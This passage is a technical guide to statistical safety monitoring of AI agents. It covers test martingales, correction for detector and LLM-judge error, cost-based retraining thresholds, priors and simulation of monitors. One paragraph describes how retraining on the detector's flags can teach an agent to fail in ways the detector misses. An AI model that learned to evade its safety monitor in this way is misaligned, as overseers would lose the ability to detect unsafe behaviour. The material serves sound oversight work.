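*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of such overlap in a controlled experiment. It studies models that forecast the next 96 values of a series and receive a new score at every step, so consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 target values. The researchers ran a test martingale, with a 5% limit on false alarms, on artificial data with no change to detect. The martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each score had fresh noise, which is within the limit, but in 58 or 59 when consecutive scores shared their noise. Keeping only every 96th score, so that none overlapped, restored the false-alarm guarantee as long as the model did not learn.

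The same thing could happen with an agent that runs continuously, without natural episodes. If the monitor labels the last 96 steps as safe or unsafe after every step, one collision produces 96 unsafe labels in a row. If it instead labelled non-overlapping blocks of 96 steps, it would count the collision once.

Han and colleagues also found that learning itself can cause false alarms. In one set of simulations, the forecasting system estimated the size of its own random errors while it ran. All 11 versions that kept updating this estimate raised false alarms in all 60 runs, although the process behind the data never changed. Eight versions with a fixed estimate did so in only 1 to 3 runs. The updating versions raised alarms because their estimates were still settling. Starting from the correct value, or waiting longer before monitoring began, removed nearly all of these alarms.

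Learning can also hide a real change. When the data shifted permanently, the learning system adjusted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the errors of a copy that did not learn stayed high. For a monitor of the unsafe rate, missing such a change is not necessarily a failure, because if the agent has adapted and p is back within λ, there is no longer a violation to find. Operators who also need to know whether the environment has changed could compare the agent with a frozen copy, preferably in simulation, since the copy might be dangerous in the real environment.

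A simpler precaution is to keep the agent fixed while the monitor collects each result. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for systems that come with a learned mathematical argument that they will stay in safe states. The agent and the argument are updated only between episodes. For a rate monitor, this means each episode's result comes from a single agent, though the next episode's may come from a different one.

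### When the detector makes mistakes

The monitor counts the episodes that a detector flags, rather than counting unsafe episodes directly. The detector might be a collision sensor or a language model that reads transcripts. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe episodes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe episodes that it does not flag.

A flag can be a correct one, with probability p × sensitivity, or a false one, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The flagged rate is the sum:

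flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose the operators tolerate an unsafe rate of 1% and the specificity is 98%. A perfectly safe agent then has 2% of its episodes flagged, twice the bound. Because the flagged rate really is above 1%, more data only strengthens the evidence for a violation that does not exist. A test martingale with λ = 0.01 and q = 0.02 would reach 20 after about 765 to 942 episodes on average. Ville's inequality does not prevent this false alarm, because it applies to the flagged rate rather than the true unsafe rate.

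The remedy is to compare the flagged rate with the rate that an agent exactly at the bound would produce. If the sensitivity is 90%, this corrected bound is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, or 2.88%.

As long as the detector flags unsafe episodes more often than safe ones, the flagged rate exceeds 2.88% exactly when p exceeds 1%. The monitor can then use 0.0288 in place of λ and otherwise work as before.

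The correction prevents the false triggers but cannot recover the information that the detector loses. When an agent's unsafe rate is twice the bound, the detector flags 3.76% of its episodes, only 1.3 times the corrected bound. With q chosen to match, a test martingale needs about 2,400 to 2,600 episodes on average to detect this agent, roughly three times as many as with a perfect detector.

In the running example, the same detector's errors barely change the count. An agent with an unsafe rate of 20% has 19.6% of its episodes flagged, because the missed unsafe episodes slightly outnumber the false flags. The two errors cancel at an unsafe rate of 16.7%. The raw count is too high below that rate and too low above it. Detector error is therefore most dangerous when the bound is small. If the bound λ were 0.001, nearly all the flags for an agent at the bound would be false.

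### Estimating the detector's error rates

Solving the equation for p gives an estimate of the true unsafe rate:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for language models that judge other models' answers.

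The formula needs the sensitivity and specificity, which operators usually have to estimate from a sample of episodes that people have checked. Even a small error in the specificity can cause false triggers. If it is really 97%, a perfectly safe agent has 3% of its episodes flagged, which is above the corrected bound of 2.88%, so a false trigger will again happen eventually. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 episodes that people have checked and found safe.

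*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a language model's failure rate is below a limit. The test uses a large set of answers labelled only by the judge, and a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. It calculates the corrected bound as above, then moves it by a margin that reflects the uncertainty in both sets. Because the test certifies a model as safe, the margin makes the bound stricter. A monitor that must avoid false triggers would move the bound the other way.

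Suppose people have checked 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe episodes, and the detector classified 98% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones correctly. For a 5% risk of error, uncertainty from the human labels alone adds a margin of about 0.72 percentage points, raising the bound on the share of episodes flagged from 2.88% to 3.60%. The detector would flag 3.60% of episodes only if the agent's true unsafe rate were about 1.8%. The monitor therefore could not reliably detect a violation between 1% and 1.8%, however long it ran, unless people checked more episodes.

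Nearly all of this margin comes from the specificity. For a given number of human labels, the margin is smallest when the operators check about 46 safe episodes for each unsafe one.

Feng and colleagues designed their test for a single analysis of a fixed sample. To monitor continuously, operators could split the allowed risk of a false trigger between two steps. They would first set the corrected bound high enough that it has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low. They would then run a test martingale against that bound with a threshold of 40, which adds at most another 2.5%, for a total risk of at most about 5%.

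### Language models as judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on simulated and real judgments. In the simulations, the judge correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 test answers and 200 human-checked ones, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes about which of two chatbots had answered better, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true value in 95% to 99% of repetitions.

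Their method remains valid when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Several alternatives, including the popular prediction-powered inference, gave biased results when the human-checked sample had a different true rate from the new data. A rate monitor needs a correction that works in this case, because operators use the monitor to find out whether the true rate has changed.

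A judge is not always worth using. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected score with an estimate made directly from the same human labels. None of the seven judges they examined on the chatbot votes was accurate enough for the corrected score to do better, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their condition, the detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would be worth using at an unsafe rate near 20%. At a rate of 1%, direct human labelling would give an estimate with less than half the variance of the corrected score.

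The detector may also not work equally well on the agent after retraining. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. Fiedler scored judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Any bias from reusing the error rates is inversely proportional to this score. In one subject, correcting both models' results with the same error rates ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence.

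Suppose retraining teaches an agent to fail in less obvious ways, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. With the old corrected bound of 2.88%, the monitor would miss unsafe rates up to about 1.5%, although the operators tolerate only 1%. Sensitivity could easily fall like this if the detector's flags also determine the penalties during retraining, since the agent would then learn to avoid flags, and the remaining unsafe behaviour would be the kind the detector misses. Operators would therefore need a new human-checked sample, as well as a new count, after each retraining.

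## How should the threshold, prior, minimum and checking schedule be set?

A team can derive most of the settings from two unsafe rates and two costs, then test them on simulated agents before the monitor controls a real one. The steps are:

1. Write down what counts as an episode and what counts as an unsafe event.
2. Fix the tolerated bound λ and a higher rate that the monitor must catch.
3. Estimate the cost of a needless retraining and the cost of leaving a violation alone.
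4. Choose a prior and turn the two costs into a trigger threshold.
5. Choose when the monitor checks, including the earliest check.
6. Simulate the monitor at several true unsafe rates and adjust the settings until the error rates are acceptable.

### Episodes, the bound and the margin

The bound has no fixed meaning until the team defines an episode. Suppose a delivery robot has a 10% chance of an unsafe event on each trip. The unsafe rate is 0.1 if an episode is one trip, but 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, if an episode is a round of two trips. The second rate is close to a bound of 0.2, although the robot behaves the same in both cases. The team should also decide how to treat abandoned episodes and who or what labels episodes as unsafe. If a detector labels them, the team has to correct the bound for the detector's errors.

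The team needs a second rate because no monitor can quickly distinguish 0.2 from 0.21. Thall asks the doctors planning a trial for both the highest acceptable rate of toxic reactions and a higher rate that would be unacceptable. The gap between the two largely determines how much data the monitor needs. With a 5% chance of a false trigger at λ = 0.2, a single check needs about 30 episodes to have an 80% chance of catching a rate of 0.4, 110 for a rate of 0.3 and 420 for 0.25. Reijsbergen and colleagues run a web page, *Hypothesis testing for statistical model checking*, where users can set such a margin and watch several tests on simulated data.

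### A threshold from two costs

Let P be the posterior probability of a violation. If the team retrains, it risks paying for a needless retraining, with probability 1 − P. If it does not, it risks leaving a violation alone, with probability P. Retraining has the lower expected cost when

P × cost of a violation left alone > (1 − P) × cost of a needless retraining.

The team should retrain when the posterior odds of a violation, P/(1 − P), exceed the loss from a needless retraining divided by the loss from leaving a violation alone.

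Suppose each unsafe episode costs $500, retraining costs $15,000, and the next scheduled review is 200 episodes away. If retraining lowers an agent's unsafe rate from 0.4 to the bound of 0.2, it prevents 40 unsafe episodes before the review and saves $20,000. Failing to retrain this agent therefore costs a net $5,000. The threshold for the odds of a violation is 15,000/5,000 = 3, so the team retrains once the probability of a violation passes 75%. If retraining cost only $2,000, the threshold would be 1/9, or a probability of 10%.

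Ji and Filieri's threshold of 1 is right when the two costs are equal, which in this example would mean a retraining cost of $10,000.

With a uniform prior and λ = 0.2, the prior odds are 4 to 1, so posterior odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a Bayes factor of only 0.75.

The calculation treats every violation as if the rate were 0.4. Retraining an agent with a rate of 0.25 would prevent only 10 unsafe episodes, saving $5,000, which is less than retraining costs. At these prices, retraining breaks even at a rate of 0.35. A team that has promised to keep its agent's rate below 0.2 will therefore sometimes have to retrain at a loss.

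### Why repeated decisions complicate the calculation

A team that decides not to retrain can reconsider at the next check. Ten more episodes at an unsafe-behaviour rate of 0.4 cost about $1,000 more than ten at the bound, and the extra data might save the team a needless $15,000 retraining. The option to wait therefore justifies a higher threshold than the team would use if it could decide only once.

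The opposite mistake is to compare the cost of retraining with the harm from the next batch alone. In the example, the harm from one batch ($1,000) is always less than the cost of retraining ($15,000), so the team would never retrain, even if it were certain of a violation. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tested a similar rule on models that classify a stream of data. The rule was to retrain whenever the current batch's loss from using an old model exceeded the cost of retraining. On all nine data streams, it led to less frequent retraining than the best schedule chosen in hindsight.

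Their own method, CARA, keeps a threshold but tunes it on 25 past batches to minimise the total cost. On eight of the nine streams, it came closer to the best schedule than the one-batch rule did. On records of electricity prices, its cost was 8% above the minimum, compared with 286% and 157% for two standard detectors that retrain whenever the data seem to have changed. CARA retrained 2.4 times on average, while the detectors retrained 20 and 11.6 times. Retraining at fixed intervals, with the interval tuned the same way, did best on two of the streams but much worse than the tuned threshold on several others.

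In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) decide when to retrain by forecasting the benefit, rather than by waiting for errors to accumulate. They use the record of earlier models to predict the future error rates of the current model and a retrained one, with a Beta distribution for each prediction. They then compare the 95th percentile of the total cost, a pessimistic estimate, with and without retraining. This method had the lowest cost on six of seven data sets.

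In Regol and colleagues' tests on the electricity data, the method retrained 0.1 times on average when the cost of retraining was high and 2.5 times when it was low. The best possible schedules retrained 0 and 5.6 times, respectively. A standard change detector retrained once on average in both cases, because it has no setting for cost. Regol and colleagues also found that a wrong estimate of the cost ratio did little damage, which is reassuring because few teams can put an exact cost on an unsafe episode.

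Their method needs several past models, each tested on later data. A team that has retrained its agent only once or twice has to use simulation instead.

### Choosing the prior

With a threshold of 3 on the posterior odds, the prior strongly affects early decisions. The table compares a uniform prior, a prior with half its weight on each side of 0.2, and a prior from a team whose earlier sessions suggest an unsafe rate of about 0.1.

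| Prior | Unsafe episodes to trigger, first 10 | Unsafe episodes to trigger, first 50 | Trigger after 10 episodes, rate 0.2 | Trigger after 10 episodes, rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 3 | 12 | 32% | 83% |
| Beta(1, 3.1), equal weight | 4 | 13 | 12% | 62% |
| Beta(2, 18), earlier sessions | 6 | 15 | 0.6% | 17% |

The equal-weight prior is a sensible default because it makes the posterior odds equal to the Bayes factor. For any bound λ, Beta(1, b) has half its weight on each side of λ if b = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − λ). With λ = 0.001, this gives the Beta(1, 693) prior that worked well for the very small bound.

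A prior from earlier sessions prevents most early false triggers if the agent still behaves as it did then, but it can also delay a justified trigger if retraining has made the agent worse. If a faulty retraining raises the rate of unsafe behaviour to 0.4, the third prior cuts the chance of a trigger after ten episodes from 62% to 17%.

The danger is greater if the team pools all its old episodes. Ten sessions of 100 episodes, 10% of them unsafe, would give a prior worth 1,000 episodes, and the monitor would behave as if it had never reset its count. The relevant quantity is how much the rate has varied from one retraining to the next, so ten sessions are closer to ten observations than to a thousand.

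Thall recommends that a prior for small trials carry the weight of one patient, or two at most. He gives the example of an optimistic investigator who expects 80% of patients to respond and uses a Beta(80, 20) prior. If none of the first 20 patients responded, the estimated response rate would still be 67%. A prior with the same average but the weight of one patient would give an estimate of 4%.

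Some trials base the prior on past experience but keep it wide. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* sets the mean of its prior at 25%, the complication rate seen earlier. The prior still leaves a 25% chance that the true rate is 40% or more. *Navigating challenges in pediatric trial conduct* describes a simulation of one trial design under six priors, from uninformative to informative, including flexible ones meant to cope when the data contradict the experts. A team can likewise run its simulations once with each prior it is considering.

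### Simulating the monitor

To simulate the monitor, the team picks a true unsafe rate, generates thousands of artificial sessions at that rate, and runs the monitor on each one as it would run in practice. The share of sessions with a trigger is the false-trigger rate if the true rate is at or below λ, and the detection rate if the true rate is above λ. The team repeats this for other true rates. Statisticians call the results the monitor's operating characteristics.

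The next table does this for the running example, with the equal-weight prior and checks after 10, 20 and 30 episodes. With a threshold of 3, the monitor triggers at 4 unsafe episodes in 10, 6 in 20 or 8 in 30. With a threshold of 10, it triggers at 5, 7 or 10 unsafe episodes at the same checks. The average number of episodes is counted up to the trigger, or to episode 30 if the monitor never triggers.

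| True unsafe rate | Threshold 3: triggers | Threshold 3: average episodes | Threshold 10: triggers | Threshold 10: average episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.4% | 30 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 26 | 12% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 20 | 50% | 24 |
| 0.4 | 97% | 15 | 86% | 19 |

The threshold of 3 came from the cost calculation for a single decision, and the table shows that it is too low for repeated decisions. For an agent at the bound, raising the threshold to 10 saves about $2,900 per session in needless retraining. For an agent with a rate of 0.4, the longer delay costs about $380 in the first 30 episodes, and somewhat more later from agents that have still not triggered retraining. The higher threshold is cheaper unless agents that exceed the bound are several times as common as agents at the bound.

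The monitor first checks after ten episodes, so ten is also the minimum sample size. It doesn't have to wait for all ten if it has already counted enough unsafe episodes to make a trigger certain (four or five, depending on the threshold).

Medical trials publish tables like this in their protocols. For the cell therapy trial with a toxicity limit of 30%, Thall reports that the rule stopped a treatment early in 16% of simulations when the true rate was at the limit, and in 40%, 66% and 86% when it was 40%, 50% and 60% respectively. The median number of patients treated falls from 16 to 8. Dunn and colleagues also give the spread of sample sizes, which shows how long chance could delay stopping. *PIONEER-Panc* reduces its rule to three counts that anyone can check without software: 5 toxic reactions in 10 patients, 8 in 20 or 12 in 30.

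Exact calculation works, as in the table above, when episodes are independent and the rate is constant. Simulation is needed when the rate drifts, episodes come in clusters or the detector makes mistakes, and the team should include all three in the simulation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a fixed baseline may not be adequate when deployed agents learn or drift. Each simulated session should also be as long as a real one, because false triggers keep accumulating after episode 30. With 10,000 simulated sessions, an estimated false-trigger rate near 5% is accurate to about 0.4 percentage points.

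### Retraining on a schedule

Many teams already retrain at regular intervals, so they need a monitor only to tell them when to retrain early. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes two schedules for predictive models based on this idea. The monitor ranks each new observation by how unusual it is relative to earlier ones. If the data have not changed, every rank is equally likely, and the test martingale, which tracks the capital from bets on certain ranks, is not expected to grow. An alarm is therefore evidence that the data have changed, but the change may not have made the model worse.

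One method splits the training data into three parts and runs three martingales, each with at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 by luck. It retrains only if at least two of them reach 100. The expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03, and a false retraining requires at least two, so its probability is at most 1.5%.

Because a test martingale is slow to detect late changes, both schedules add a second score. In the variable schedule, this is a Shiryaev–Roberts score whose threshold equals the number of observations the model should last. Vovk and colleagues ran simulations with a target lifespan of one million observations and no change in the data. The average lifespan was 1.125 million observations, but a quarter of the models would have triggered retraining before 320,000.

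Teams that have to plan retraining in advance may prefer the fixed schedule, which keeps a set date unless there is strong evidence of a change. The threshold for its CUSUM score was chosen by simulation to keep the chance of a false alarm within a million observations below 1%. A threshold of 360,000 gave false alarms in 939 of 100,000 simulations, or 0.94%, but allowing for simulation error, the true rate could have been 1.04%, so the schedule uses 400,000. The whole fixed schedule has at most a 3% chance of retraining early by mistake.

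### How often to check

The next table adds a two-check schedule to the earlier comparison of one check and twenty, with the same uniform prior and Bayes factor threshold of 10. It also shows how often each schedule detects an agent whose rate of unsafe behaviour is 0.4.

| Checks | False trigger, rate 0.1 | False trigger, rate 0.2 | Trigger, rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after every episode | 2.0% | 13.9% | 74% |
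| after 10 and 20 episodes | 0.2% | 5.2% | 62% |
| after 20 episodes only | 0.04% | 3.2% | 58% |

Much of the difference between the schedules comes from using the same threshold for all of them. If the monitor with two checks triggers at 4 rather than 5 unsafe episodes in the first 10, its chance of a false trigger for an agent at the bound rises to 13.0%, and it catches 72% of agents with a rate of 0.4. These figures are almost the same as those for checking after every episode. Frequent checks mainly help with agents that have very high rates of unsafe behaviour. If an agent's rate is 0.9, a monitor that checks after every episode has an 81% chance of triggering after two episodes.

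Checking in batches is the natural choice when people label the episodes, because the labels arrive in batches. Vaccine researchers also work from periodic reports. Of the 18 surveillance studies in the review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, 56% analysed their data weekly and 28% monthly.

A team that plans its checks in advance can also decide how much of its false-trigger allowance to use at each one. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that such plans assume earlier data will not change. That assumption fails if reviewers later relabel some episodes, so the team should either wait until labels are final or simulate the corrections as well.

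### Several properties at once

A team may want separate limits on collisions, near misses, spilled loads and blocked exits. If each of the four monitors has a 5% chance of ever triggering falsely, the chance that at least one will can be as high as 20%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance to at most 5% by dividing it equally among the monitors, so each gets 1.25%. *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* mentions this correction for trials that test several doses side by side.

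With test martingales, the correction raises each threshold from 20 to 80. If q = 0.4 and the agent's unsafe rate is also 0.4, the expected delay grows from 29–35 episodes to 42–49. The allowance need not be split equally, and a team could give half of it to collisions so that the monitor detects them sooner.

Alternatively, the team can average the four scores and trigger when the average reaches 20. This never triggers later than the Bonferroni version, because a single score of 80 brings the average to at least 20, and it triggers earlier if several scores rise together. But the alarm shows only that the agent probably exceeds at least one of the limits, and the team has to work out which.

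### Confirming an alarm before retraining

A false alarm does less harm if it leads to a closer look before any retraining. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes a rule under which a high posterior probability of excess risk, for example above 0.9, is a reason to consider stopping the trial. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists four possible responses to a problem with an AI agent: block the action, roll back, continue with reduced functions or escalate.

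For a rate monitor, a first alarm could start a confirmation run, and only a second alarm would start retraining. Suppose the first alarm uses the threshold of 3 from the simulation table, and the second requires at least 6 unsafe episodes in 20 new ones. An agent at the bound has a 31% chance of the first alarm and then a 20% chance of the second, so its chance of needless retraining is about 6%. An agent with a rate of 0.4 has an 84% chance of retraining. With a single stage and a threshold of 10, the chance of retraining was 12% for the agent at the bound and 86% for the agent with a rate of 0.4.

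The confirmation run halves the needless retraining with little loss of detection, but an agent with a rate of 0.4 has about six more unsafe episodes on average. The run must use only new episodes, because reusing the old ones would count the same bad luck twice. A team could avoid the extra harm by doing the run in a simulator, if the simulator is realistic. Turning off the agent's random exploration would also make the run safer, but the run would then measure a different rate from the one that raised the alarm.

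Teams also have to carry out the second step. In the vaccine review, only a third of the studies included a more rigorous follow-up of the signals they found.

### Bayesian triggers for language-model agents

*Bayesian-Agent* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Beta distributions and related counts to maintain the skills of language-model agents. A skill is a reusable set of written instructions for a type of task. The model does not change. After each task, a checker records success or failure, and the system updates its estimate of the skill's reliability.

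The response depends on the evidence:

- If the same kind of failure occurs twice, the system adds a patch to the instructions.
- After at least four uses in at least three different contexts, it may split the skill.
- After at least three uses with an estimated success rate of 72% or more, it shortens the instructions.
- After at least three failures with an estimated success rate below 45%, it marks the skill for retirement.

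Wu and colleagues tested this on 40 financial tasks against a version that used the raw success rate. When their own software ran the agent, the Bayesian version solved 28 tasks with each of two DeepSeek models, while the raw-rate version solved 15 and 18. The Bayesian version also used more than twice as much text, partly because the raw-rate version often stopped before producing an output file. When different software ran the agent, both versions solved 21 tasks with one model, and with the other the Bayesian version solved 26 and the raw-rate version 23.

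They also calculated that, with a uniform prior and one observation, the Bayesian estimate has a smaller average squared error than the raw rate if the true success rate is between about 9% and 91%. With many observations, the range narrows to about 15% to 85%. The raw rate is therefore more accurate for a skill that almost always works or an agent that is almost never unsafe.

The triggers are fixed defaults, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often these triggers retire a good skill. A skill that works 70% of the time has a 16% chance of failing at least three times in its first five uses, which is enough to retire it unless a patch improves it first. Simulating the rule at several true success rates would show whether it retires good skills too often.
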